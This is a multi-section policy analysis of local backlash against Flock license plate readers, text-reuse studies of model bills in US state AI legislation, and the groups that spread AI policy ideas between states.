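Except for the Examiner, all of these groups campaign against plate readers. The institute's list includes a few places twice, and some entries have little to do with privacy. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and the sheriff in St. Louis County, Minnesota, gave up on his cameras after thieves took half of them. Hewitt, Texas, lost the state money that had paid for its program.

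### Flock's new customers

A Flock spokesperson told reporters in August that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. Langley told NPR that Flock would add seven new customers for each one that left. Neither gave totals. If 165 places had left by August, a ratio of ten to one implies about 1,650 new ones in eight months, which would be very fast growth for a company that says it serves more than 5,000 communities. The spokesperson may also have been using "nonrenewals" narrowly, since the institute classes most of the departures it lists as early terminations. But even at two to one, Flock would have grown during its worst year, and 284 departures would be about 4% of its law enforcement customers.

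Both sides' numbers could be right if most new contracts came from places where few people were watching. Flock has not said where its new customers are, so this is a guess, but Texas is an example of how it can happen. In 2023 the legislature unanimously raised the cost of car insurance by $1 to fight thefts of catalytic converters. The Texas Tribune found that a little-known state agency had since spent at least $30 million of that money on at least 3,200 Flock cameras, about a quarter of those in the state. The bill's sponsors said surveillance cameras never came up when they were considering the bill.

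The agency can defend the spending by pointing to about 1,660 catalytic converter cases that it says plate reader searches helped clear in 2025. Its chair, Miguel Rodriguez, suggested putting state cameras along state roads in places that had refused Flock, adding that "there's nothing that they can tell us". Days after Pflugerville's vote, the governor's office paused state money for local Flock grants after the Tribune asked about its findings.

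### Denver changes vendors

Denver's council voted 12–0 in May 2025 to reject a longer Flock contract, after the mayor's office withdrew its support. The office said it would extend the existing pilot anyway, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025). It later arranged a no-cost extension, which stayed under the $500,000 threshold for a council vote. Denver7 reported that the new terms included a $100,000 penalty for each time Flock shared data with the federal government.

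On March 31, 2026, the council voted 7–6 to replace Flock's 110 cameras with 50 from Axon, a company best known for police body cameras, for $150,000 over one year. Councilmember Sarah Parady wanted an ordinance first, because without one the mayor and police could decide on expansions themselves. Kevin Flynn thought the contract had "stronger safeguards and recourse than an ordinance will have", according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Flynn had a point, since contract penalties bind a vendor directly, but this contract lasts one year and covers only Axon.

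The ACLU of Colorado opposed the Axon deal as well, and complained that council members received the contract five days before a committee voted on it. Axon has its own contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found a handful of cities making the same switch. It also reported that Axon sells cameras that attach to streetlamps and blend in with their surroundings. If those cameras spread, residents will be able to spot and map fewer of the cameras around them.

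### Few rules that outlast a contract

Most places canceled their contracts without adopting a rule that would bind the next vendor. A handful of the institute's entries mention such a rule, though the entries are short and may leave some out. Bolivar, Missouri, and Sedona, Arizona, banned plate readers. El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from deploying more without its approval. The Los Angeles Police Commission now requires public input and its own vote on any new plate reader contract, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

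Austin went furthest. Its council passed a general surveillance ordinance, the TRUST Act, by 10–0 on April 23, 2026, ten months after the Flock program lapsed. Bradshaw's *What To Know About Austin's TRUST Act* identifies the immediate cause as a separate proposal to put cameras in city parks. The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), the February draft of the resolution ordering the ordinance, called for council approval of grants and data-sharing agreements as well as purchases. Vendors' contracts would have to include the approved use policy, which should prevent the mismatch that auditors found between Flock's terms and the council's limit. Flock has since paid for an Axios article, *Flock on Austin's path for safer public tech*, which argues that the company's policies fit the new law.

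The few examples suggest that a city's size affects how it responds. Austin, Los Angeles and Atlanta have staff to run a review and advocates to ask for one. Bolivar and Sedona are small, and a ban takes almost no work to administer. Party seems to matter less than it did at first. Several liberal college towns had dropped Flock by February 2026, but by October so had Midland, Texas, and many rural sheriffs.

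Republican governors also issued orders, but these left large gaps. On August 31, Florida's transportation department revoked permits for plate readers along state highways, which did not affect city streets or county roads. Several Florida counties canceled their contracts anyway. The Texas order limited state money but let local agencies spend city, county, federal or private funds, as EFF (2026) pointed out.

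Opposition to data centers also grew quickly, but councils more often responded to it with general rules, usually a pause on development. The tools councils have probably explain much of the difference. They control land through zoning, which applies to every developer, so a moratorium is the obvious response to data centers. A plate reader program is a contract with one company, so the obvious response is to cancel it. A data center moratorium therefore hurts the whole industry, while canceling a Flock contract can help a competitor such as Axon.

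### How much power business lost

Flock lost much of what Culpepper says gives business its advantage in quiet politics, including officials' deference to its expertise. The police chief in Bellingham, Massachusetts, had told residents that the system only read license plates. During an investigation, he learned that it also had an AI tool for searching video with plain-language descriptions, and the town dropped Flock. When Langley wrote to customers that activists were mounting a "coordinated attack", the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied that his residents' questions were "democracy in action". The city ended its contract soon afterward.

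Flock also made concessions to customers who stayed. In August 2026 it cut the default period for keeping data from 30 days to seven. That change may affect more drivers than any city ordinance, although the ACLU found the company's new measures largely unsatisfying and Flock could reverse them.

Culpepper's claim fits the wider industry less well. Rivals picked up some of Flock's customers, and police hubs that combine many kinds of data attracted little opposition. It is also unclear how much the average voter came to care about plate readers. Commissioners in Davidson County, North Carolina, dropped the cameras after 14 people spoke against them. Such decisions may have resulted more from skilled advocates making use of a scandal, as Wilson describes, than from a change in what most voters cared about.

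Flock's losses may also lead to more losses, whatever the public thinks. In October 2026, Richmond, Virginia, announced that it would not renew its contract because, the mayor said, the cameras had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them.

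## How much state AI legislation is copied from model bills?

When a sentence in a state bill comes from a software company or a civil rights group, nothing in the bill shows it, and the legislator who introduced the bill may not know. Researchers look for borrowed wording by using computers to measure *text reuse*, the wording that bills share with each other or with a template.

The evidence so far suggests that few AI bills copy much from a model bill. The largest search found 25 substantial matches among 1,804 bills, counting only bills that shared at least ten sentences with a model. That doesn't settle how much influence the writers of model bills have, because the search could miss a bill that borrowed only a definition, and one definition can determine whom a law covers.

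### How a computer finds a copied sentence

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) did the search for *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report that the ACLU and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility released in January 2026. They used keywords such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition" to find bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, excluding budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, which are generally in Spanish. This left 1,564 bills from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress.

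They then split three model bills into sentences and ignored sentences with fewer than ten words. For each remaining sentence, a program searched every bill for the closest stretch of text and scored their similarity from 0 to 100%.

Suppose a model bill reads, "A company must tell a worker when software is the controlling factor in a decision." A state bill has the same sentence with "substantial" in place of "controlling." Both words have 11 letters, and they share three in the same order (n, t and i), so turning one into the other takes eight deletions and eight insertions, or 16 changes. Each sentence has 83 characters, counting spaces and the period, for a total of 166. Sixteen is 9.6% of 166, so the similarity score is 90.4%.

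The researchers counted any score of 80% or above as a match, so this pair qualifies. The method can therefore find sentences that legislative staff have lightly edited. But the score reflects only how many letters changed. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" could bring thousands of employers under a law, and the program would still report a close match.

The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a model only if it matched at least ten of the model's sentences. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in September 2024, easily met that threshold. Its sentences follow those of a civil rights group's model bill almost one for one, in the same order, but it omits the model's section on data security.

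### The 25 matches

The model behind that bill is the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), which would ban discriminatory algorithms, require an independent audit wherever harm is plausible, and let individuals sue. The second model came from Workday, a company that sells human resources software. It would have companies assess their own automated decision tools, meaning software that makes or informs decisions about people. ALEC, a group of companies and legislators, finalized the third, the *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, in August 2024. It would create a state AI office that could offer a company reduced fines and other relief for up to 12 months while it tests a product, with one possible extension.

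| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 7 | 10 | 8 | 25 |

The total agrees with the researchers' breakdown by place, which has five matches in Congress, all to the Lawyers' Committee's model, and 20 across 11 states. The split by year is a little less certain, because their text identifies six bills from 2024 that match Workday's model, but their chart shows five for that year. The chart may count one of the six under 2023.

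The 25 matches make up 1.4% of the bills, but the sponsors of most of the other bills had no reason to borrow from these models. Roughly 30% of the sample set up task forces, and more than 500 bills dealt with deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Another 319 bills put duties on companies to protect consumers from AI systems, as the Lawyers' Committee and Workday models would. If all 21 matches to those two models are among those 319 bills, as seems likely, they make up about 6.6% of them.

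The researchers tested only three of the many model bills. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers seven AI policies, two of them on deepfakes. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the Communications Workers of America union, mentions a menu of model legislation from an AFL-CIO affiliate committee and a model that Consumer Reports was developing. The search also stopped in April 2025, so it missed the AI safety law that Illinois adopted in July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes that law as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set.

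The ACLU has a stake in the subject. It endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, and one of its lawyers has criticized Workday's model bill. The researchers published their thresholds and applied the same test to all three model bills, so any bias is more likely to come from their choice of bills than from the counts.

### Which text came first

A match doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, when most legislatures had finished for the year, yet four bills from 2023 match it. The committee built the model partly from earlier proposals, including a federal privacy bill and California's AB 331, so some of the four may be sources for the model.

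ALEC credits Utah's SB 149, from 2024, as the inspiration for its model act, so the single match in Utah is probably the law ALEC started from. ALEC also names a 2025 Montana bill as the inspiration for its Right to Compute Act, which would limit government restrictions on owning and using computing power. In both cases, an interest group took an idea from one state and offered it to the others.

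A bill can also match a model bill because both drew on the same source. AB 331 defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That is nearly the definition Congress adopted in 2020, so a bill's author could have taken it from federal law without seeing any model bill. The ten-sentence rule makes such false matches less likely, because a few standard definitions are not enough to meet it.

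The matches also don't show which legislatures rely most on other people's drafts. Hertel-Fernandez found that in 1995 ALEC's bills did best where legislators had the least policy capacity. Gray and colleagues (2018) studied 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014 and found that legislatures with fewer resources copied more text from states that had already acted.

Twelve of the 20 state matches for AI come from Illinois, New York, California and Massachusetts, whose legislators work full time or close to it. But busy legislatures also introduce more bills. New York, Massachusetts and California introduced the most AI bills, and matches made up between 1.7% and 1.8% of the total in each. Most of the other states have only one or two matches, which is too few to test whether legislative capacity affects copying.

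### Repetition within a state

Copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common, according to Kim's conference summary, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*. Her dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), analyzed the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. She looked for similarity among the bills themselves instead of starting from a list of model bills.

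Some of that repetition is routine. A sponsor whose bill fails can introduce the same text again in the next session. Legislators also file duplicates within a single session, which Kim interprets mainly as a way to signal a position. Across states, she found bills with similar language but little evidence of direct copying. She found only limited reuse of text from another state's earlier session, and suggests that legislators were borrowing cautiously.

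Because of these habits, the 25 matches may represent fewer than 25 decisions to use a model bill. If a senator and a representative each introduce the same bill in 2023, it fails, and both reintroduce it in 2025, a search would find four copied bills, although someone decided to use the model only once. Illinois has three of the nine Workday matches, and they may not represent three separate decisions.

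### The 2019 search of a million bills

The best-known study of copied legislation covered bills on every subject, not just AI. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation that compared nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress with known model bills. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied, more than 2,100 of which became law.

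That was only about 1% of the bills, close to the figure for AI bills, though the two aren't strictly comparable. The journalists counted bills copied almost entirely from any of many models, while the search of AI bills counted those that shared ten sentences with any of three models. The 2019 figures do show that a small percentage can still mean many laws. One ALEC model, which made it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue, appeared in at least 32 states and passed in 12.

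The journalists also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation. Twenty did not know where the bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it, and five insisted that it was their own work even though several passages matched a model nearly word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was surprised to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills, 13 of which became law. He was the main sponsor of only one. House members in Pennsylvania recruit co-sponsors with short memos that don't include the bill's text or its author's name.

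Some copied bills had wide support, such as those that made voting easier for members of the military. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, defended the practice, saying "This is how all laws are written". She has a point, since a legislator who borrows a tested definition may write a better law than one who invents a new one. Copying is harder to defend when the sponsor doesn't know whose interests the borrowed wording serves.

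### Workday's "controlling factor"

The fullest account of a company's model AI bill is *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, published by the news site The Record in March 2024. The reporter obtained a draft marked confidential that had apparently been circulating widely among state lawmakers and their aides.

Workday had a lot at stake because more than half of the Fortune 500 used its software and a job applicant, Derek Mobley, was suing it. Mobley, a Black man over 40, said he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, which he alleged discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday said the suit had no merit. A federal court has since allowed discrimination claims in the case to proceed against Workday as well as the employers, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's guide *Workplace AI Regulation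 in 2026* (2026).

In October 2023 Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president, told Maryland lawmakers that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. Another Workday lobbyist testified in Washington state that December, alongside executives from Microsoft and Salesforce. Between January 8 and February 15, 2024, legislators introduced bills with wording close to Workday's in New York, Washington, Rhode Island, Connecticut, Illinois and California.

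The most important clause in Workday's draft limited the rules to tools "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor" behind a consequential decision, such as whom to hire.

A company might receive 500 applications, rank them with software, and have a recruiter read the top 20 and hire one person. The company can say that the recruiter made the decision and the ranking was only advice. If that is right, the law doesn't apply, even though nobody read the other 480 applications. A rejected applicant could reply that the software controlled the decision to reject *them*, but would first have to know it was used. Hayley Tsukayama of EFF told The Record that an employer who considered its tool exempt wouldn't have to tell workers it was using one.

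Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the clause "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". He and other critics also objected that the bills relied on *impact assessments*, in which a company documents the risks of its own tool, instead of independent audits. Cody Venzke, the ACLU lawyer, pointed out that neither Workday's model nor the bills based on it let workers sue.

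Workday replied that the law should distinguish between decisions that AI controls and those controlled by an informed person who uses AI's advice and is accountable for the result. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's bill put the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department in charge of enforcement. Critics doubted that public agencies had the staff or expertise to police AI in every workplace.

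Workday's distinction is reasonable in principle, since a manager who reads every application and glances at a score is doing something different from one who approves whatever list the software produces. But the employer decides whether its own tool is covered, and if it decides the tool isn't, it doesn't have to write the assessment that might show otherwise.

### How much of this was Workday's doing?

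Workday's part in the bills is clear in three states. James Maroney, a Connecticut senator who leads a multistate group of legislators, said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing her bill, AB 2930, quoted Morse as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

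In other states, lobbying and matching bills did not always go together. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, yet both states have bills that match its model, and Illinois has more of them than any other state. Morse spoke in person in Maryland, but no legislator there had introduced a bill by the time the article was published. The Illinois and Rhode Island sponsors may have copied another state's bill without dealing with Workday.

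The disputed phrase was also in a California bill nearly a year before the draft became public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331* (2023), an analysis from that April, describes an earlier bill by Bauer-Kahan covering tools meant to "make, or be a controlling factor in making, consequential decisions". The listed supporters included the state NAACP conference and Oakland Privacy, and 19 business trade associations opposed it, so it would be odd to call it an industry bill. Pham and colleagues say they don't know whether Workday took the phrase from California or suggested it to legislators before the draft became public.

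California's bill covered software that makes a decision outright or is "a" controlling factor in one. Workday's draft used "the" controlling factor, which an employer could read as excluding any tool that shared control with a person. A text-matching program would barely detect the difference.

Matches to Workday's model bill fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. The incomplete year probably doesn't explain the drop, since many legislatures introduce most of their bills early in the year and matches to the Lawyers' Committee's model rose over the same months. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition to the model in 2024 may have contributed. That is plausible, but the drop reflects the choices of only a few legislators. Workday could also have revised its draft, and a search based on the 2024 version might miss bills based on a later one.

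The phrase "controlling factor" became less common in later bills. A later version of AB 2930 replaced it with "substantial factor", according to the bill summary on CalMatters, a California news site. In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill, which the governor vetoed, covering systems intended to "autonomously make, or be a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", as quoted in Cooley's *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use as Laws Evolve* (2025). Connecticut's law on AI in employment, signed in May 2026, also uses "substantial factor", according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*.

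The critics seem to have gained something with the word "substantial." An employer whose software ranks 500 applicants would have trouble arguing that the ranking was not a substantial factor. But Virginia's sentence has the same structure as California's, with "autonomously" added, and each state can define "substantial" narrowly, so the word alone doesn't show how many employers a law would reach.

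### Why few copied bills can still mean strong influence

A definition can matter more than the rest of a bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) lists the duties in that bill, which include impact assessments, notices to the people affected and a program for managing discrimination risks. All of them depend on whether software counts as an "automated decision tool", so whoever writes that definition decides which companies have duties under the bill.

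To measure how much of a bill can depend on one definition, Pham and colleagues counted cross-references among the 60 defined terms in a federal privacy bill. "Individual" appeared in 36 of the other 59 definitions, and "covered data" in 26. A lobbyist who narrowed "covered data" would change the meaning of dozens of other provisions without editing them.

The search required ten matching sentences, so it would miss a bill that copied only Workday's one-sentence definition. Kim's finding that copying between states is mostly confined to definitions is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Definitions determine a bill's reach, and they seem to be what legislators borrow most from other states.

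Paraphrasing also hides borrowing. The invented model sentence about the controlling factor could be reworded as "Workers have a right to know whenever a program largely settles what happens to them." The idea is much the same, but the score would fall well below 80%. The journalists behind the 2019 investigation acknowledged that their search could also miss paraphrased borrowing.

Judging bills by their substance rather than their wording gives a higher count. The CWA guide says legislators in at least 11 states introduced "Workday Bills", compared with six states in the text search. It cites an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose staff had campaigned against such bills and may have used the label broadly. For example, the list includes Colorado, although the same guide praises Colorado's 2024 AI law as good for workers. The guide doesn't name the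 bills, so the list may refer to a different Colorado bill. The true number is probably between six and 11, depending on how similar a bill must be to count.

The search missed a well-documented case in Connecticut. Maroney acknowledged receiving Workday's model, and The Record found that key language in his bill matched it nearly verbatim, but the bill fell below the ten-sentence threshold. One reason may be that the researchers compared only the most recent version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his when the article appeared. They also shortened the 245 bills that ran to more than 5,000 words, keeping an average of 23% of the text, mostly passages around their AI keywords. Some copied sentences may have been cut before the comparison.

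Influence can also appear in what a bill leaves out. AB 331 originally let people sue over violations. An amendment later changed "person" to "public attorney" in the section on who could seek a court order, according to CalMatters' bill summary. The bill died in committee in 2023, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*. Bauer-Kahan's 2024 follow-up, AB 2930, let only public officials sue, and Workday and Microsoft supported it.

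None of this proves that a company asked for the change, and many trade associations still opposed the 2024 bill. But a bill without a right to sue is closer to what Workday proposed, and a program that looks for shared sentences can't detect that both texts leave out the same provision. The missing data security section in the AI Civil Rights Act was noticeable only because nearly everything around it had been copied. When a bill borrows only a few sentences, a researcher would have to compare its successive versions to find what someone took out.

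## Who carries AI policy ideas from one state or city to the next?

In 2024 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, failed to pass a broad AI bill aimed largely at discrimination. The bill still became the model for a law that Colorado passed the same year, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney chaired a group in which legislators from many states compared ideas, and Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's law, sat on its steering committee. A text search would detect this kind of borrowing only if Rodriguez had kept enough of Maroney's wording.

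Political scientists use the term *policy diffusion* when one government's policy choices affect another's. Ideas about AI policy have spread through legislators' groups, associations of regulators, advocacy organizations, unions and think tanks. These groups differ in who funds them and how much they have achieved.

### Why one government follows another

In a 2008 study of antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four ways that policies spread between governments. A government may *learn* from a policy's results elsewhere, *compete* for business that could go to another place, or *imitate* a government it wants to resemble, whatever the policy's results. A more powerful government may also *coerce* it.

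Few AI laws have been in force long enough for anyone to know whether they work, so legislators have mostly learned what can pass. Colorado postponed its law in 2025. Maroney, whose broad bill had by then failed twice, narrowed his next one to focus on employment decisions. He told Pluribus News, in *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in '26*, that "those are the ones that we can get now". Connecticut enacted rules on AI in employment in May 2026.

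In 2020, Vermont's AI task force, concerned about competition, advised against new AI-specific regulation and called for immediate investment to help keep the state "at the forefront", according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026).

Imitation is harder to prove. Illinois regulated the use of AI in mental health care in 2025, and legislators in New York, Florida, Massachusetts and Ohio introduced similar bills before the end of the year. It was too early to know whether the Illinois law helped patients, which suggests imitation, but legislators in all five states may have read the same alarming stories about chatbots.

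President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws tries to coerce states by threatening their broadband funding. States can coerce cities more directly by preempting their ordinances.

### Maroney's multistate group

The group began meeting in September 2023 with more than 60 lawmakers. A year later it had over 200, from more than 45 states. It met every two months. Some sessions were open to outside experts, while others were only for lawmakers and their staff. A steering committee with members from both parties chose the topics.

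The group grew out of earlier work on privacy laws, when technology companies complained about having to follow different rules in each state. Maroney hoped that by starting early, legislators could agree on common definitions and still adapt the rest to their own states. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, members said that they planned to release draft model bills by January 2025 and that no member was endorsing another's draft.

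Companies and their critics both tried to influence these legislators. Workday's executives had sent Maroney their own model bill. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, briefed the legislators on the Connecticut and Texas bills and urged them to write broad definitions and let people sue.

The steering committee's influence is easier to trace than the whole group's. Besides Maroney and Rodriguez, the committee included Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored the AI bill that Virginia's governor vetoed in 2025, and Giovanni Capriglione, the main author of Texas's AI law. But members did not all work from one draft. Capriglione, a Republican, wrote his bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. At the end of 2025, Colorado was the only state with a broad law on Maroney's model, and that law had not taken effect.

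The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) organized the meetings. It said that more than 90% of its funding came from the private sector and that it used no government grants for the group (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024, updated 2025). In a presentation, *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, FPF told legislators that its supporters included more than 220 member companies and five foundations.

There is little evidence that FPF's role was another case of lobbying through free help. FPF said the lawmakers set the agenda, and the group's best-known product was a law that much of the technology industry disliked. FPF may have had more influence over which experts the legislators heard, though no published record lists them all.

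Opponents of regulation put political pressure on FPF. Critics accused it of bringing European-style rules to the states, which it denied, and it withdrew as the group's organizer in February 2025. In April, Republican senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees technology, sent FPF a letter asking about its federal grants (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Maroney said that month that the group was "on pause" and would find a new organizer, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025). By July, the group's members were planning to meet again.

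Princeton University opened another venue that September, the State AI Policy Forum. A steering committee of legislators helps choose the topics. The forum is invitation-only, and participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it (Kshirsagar, *The State AI Policy Forum*, 2025). These rules let legislators admit confusion without embarrassment, but they also keep residents from finding out who suggested a bill's central idea there.

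### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

Insurance regulators have spread one AI policy much further than legislators have. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on December 4, 2023. A bulletin is a notice telling companies how a regulator expects them to follow the law. This one calls for insurers to have a written AI program covering governance, consumer notice, risk controls and dealings with vendors.

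By May 1, 2026, 24 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). Eleven states adopted it within five months, and 20 states and D.C. had adopted it by the end of 2024. Only four more states followed, the last being Hawaii in December 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own insurance rules, and all but New York's predate the bulletin.

States that adopted the NAIC model bulletin made few or no material changes to it, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients. Few AI bills follow a model bill that closely.

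The bulletin spread faster because one commissioner can issue it without a vote. It also requires less of a state, since it mostly applies laws that insurers already have to follow. Connecticut's insurance department adopted the text on February 26, 2024, less than three months after NAIC did, while Maroney's bill failed there that year.

Regulators from 15 states worked on the text, and NAIC put out three drafts for public comment in 2023, according to *In the Big Top Spotlight*, by the law firm Carlton Fields. Anyone could comment, but insurers and their lawyers follow such drafts as part of their work, while most policyholders have never heard of NAIC.

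Officials are also forming other networks around AI. State attorneys general have started an AI task force led by Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, and Derek Brown, a Utah Republican. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, which those offices may one day investigate, voiced support for it. In November 2025, the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) and the Center for Civic Futures launched a project offering meetings, shared information and pilot projects to all 50 states. The project aims to help governments use AI responsibly, so it may be less useful to officials deciding whether to buy a system at all.

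### Encode and the Secure AI Project

In early 2026, two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, promoted bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee that would make AI companies publish safety plans. Republicans control all three states, but the idea had first become law in Democratic California. The Secure AI Project sponsored that law, SB 53, according to the Steyer campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside organization that promotes it. New York and Illinois passed laws on the same subject after California did.

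The groups' methods are known mostly from the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), which drew on public records. In Utah, they registered lobbyists in the months before HB 286 appeared. In January, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative who introduced the bill days later. The Secure AI Project had helped shape the bill, according to TechBuzz News (2026), a Utah outlet. Encode then paid for a poll, which found broad support, and cited it in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives.

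The two groups run a similar campaign in Tennessee, called Tennesseans for AI Safety, from Washington and San Francisco. In Nebraska they hired the same law firm and had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March, about $1,000 for each of the state's 49 legislators.

The Examiner, a conservative outlet, presents the campaigns as a left-wing effort in conservative states. The lobbying and the donation are documented, but they don't show that Fiefia changed his mind. Encode's statement for his announcement praised him for "again" leading on such protections, which suggests he already agreed with the group. If so, Encode was helping an ally, as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

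The text messages were meant to draw attention to a bill that most voters had probably never heard of. Telling voters about it is useful, but the group that wanted the bill also chose the poll's questions and which results to send.

Some of Encode's funders are known. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) page lists a $250,000 general-support grant from the institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, but that is not evidence that Moskovitz funds the project.

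The White House stopped Utah's HB 286 with a one-sentence memo. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), dated February 12, calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda without naming a fault in it. Days later, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside during debate, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, said the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

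McKay had backed the losing side, and the bill might have failed anyway. But the sequence suggests that Utah's Republican leaders cared more about the White House's view than about a poll paid for by an outside group. The bill's failure is also the clearest case so far of federal pressure stopping a specific state AI bill.

### Fathom's independent verifiers

Fathom has concentrated on one idea, independent verification of AI systems. It launched in July 2024 with $25 million, according to Fathom (2024). In *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI companies, but it does not name the philanthropists there.

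Three states passed laws on independent verification in 2026, but they differ greatly. Kalkar and colleagues describe them:

| State | When | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | April | Has a state commission study whether verification organizations would be feasible and useful |
| Connecticut | May | Starts a pilot in which the state may choose up to five organizations to assess AI systems |
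| California | September | Sets up a process for approving organizations, without requiring AI companies to use them |

Illinois's law goes further in one respect by requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to have outside audits of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary license for verifiers.

Of Virginia, Connecticut and California, two adopted Fathom's idea and one agreed only to study it. Still, few ideas for regulating AI have spread so far in two years. A voluntary scheme doesn't force companies to do anything, which probably reduces opposition.

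Fathom has stayed involved since the law passed. It welcomed an executive order from California governor Gavin Newsom that speeds up the new law and brings in national experts to consider where else verification could be used. Its senior advisor Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had argued for licensed private regulators long before Fathom existed, has been appointed to a group of AI experts in the state. Her expertise makes her an obvious choice, but people who have promoted an idea for years are unlikely to be the first to conclude that it doesn't work.

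### Unions, computing rights and rent software

Unions pay for their own policy work, mostly from members' dues. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) guide to model AI legislation recommends bills that would let workers ask for a person to review an automated decision, let unions test the software for bias, and bar employers from using it to identify union organizers. CWA took these principles from a presentation by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The guide also points to a "menu" of model provisions that the UC Berkeley Labor Center was developing, from which legislators could choose.

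Unions have had more success with narrow bills than with general ones. In 2024 California barred community colleges from replacing faculty with AI, while a New York bill on automated employment decisions, which the CWA considered a good start, was "gutted in committee". The California law protects an organized group with a lot to lose, and the employers are public colleges, so private industry had little reason to fight it.

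*Right to compute* laws aim to limit AI regulation. Montana passed the first in April 2025, with support from the Frontier Institute, a think tank in the state. The law requires governments in Montana to show that any restriction on people's lawful use of their own computing equipment is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, much like the test courts apply to limits on basic rights. Montana's bill inspired ALEC's Right to Compute Act. Companies could cite laws of this kind in court to challenge AI statutes or ordinances passed later.

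Bans on rent-setting software spread mainly from city to city. Programs such as RealPage's recommend a rent for each apartment, and critics say they help landlords raise rents together by using data from competitors. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, drew national attention to the practice in 2022. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2024, and at least five more cities, including Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City, had followed by the end of 2025. New York became the first state to ban such software in October 2025.

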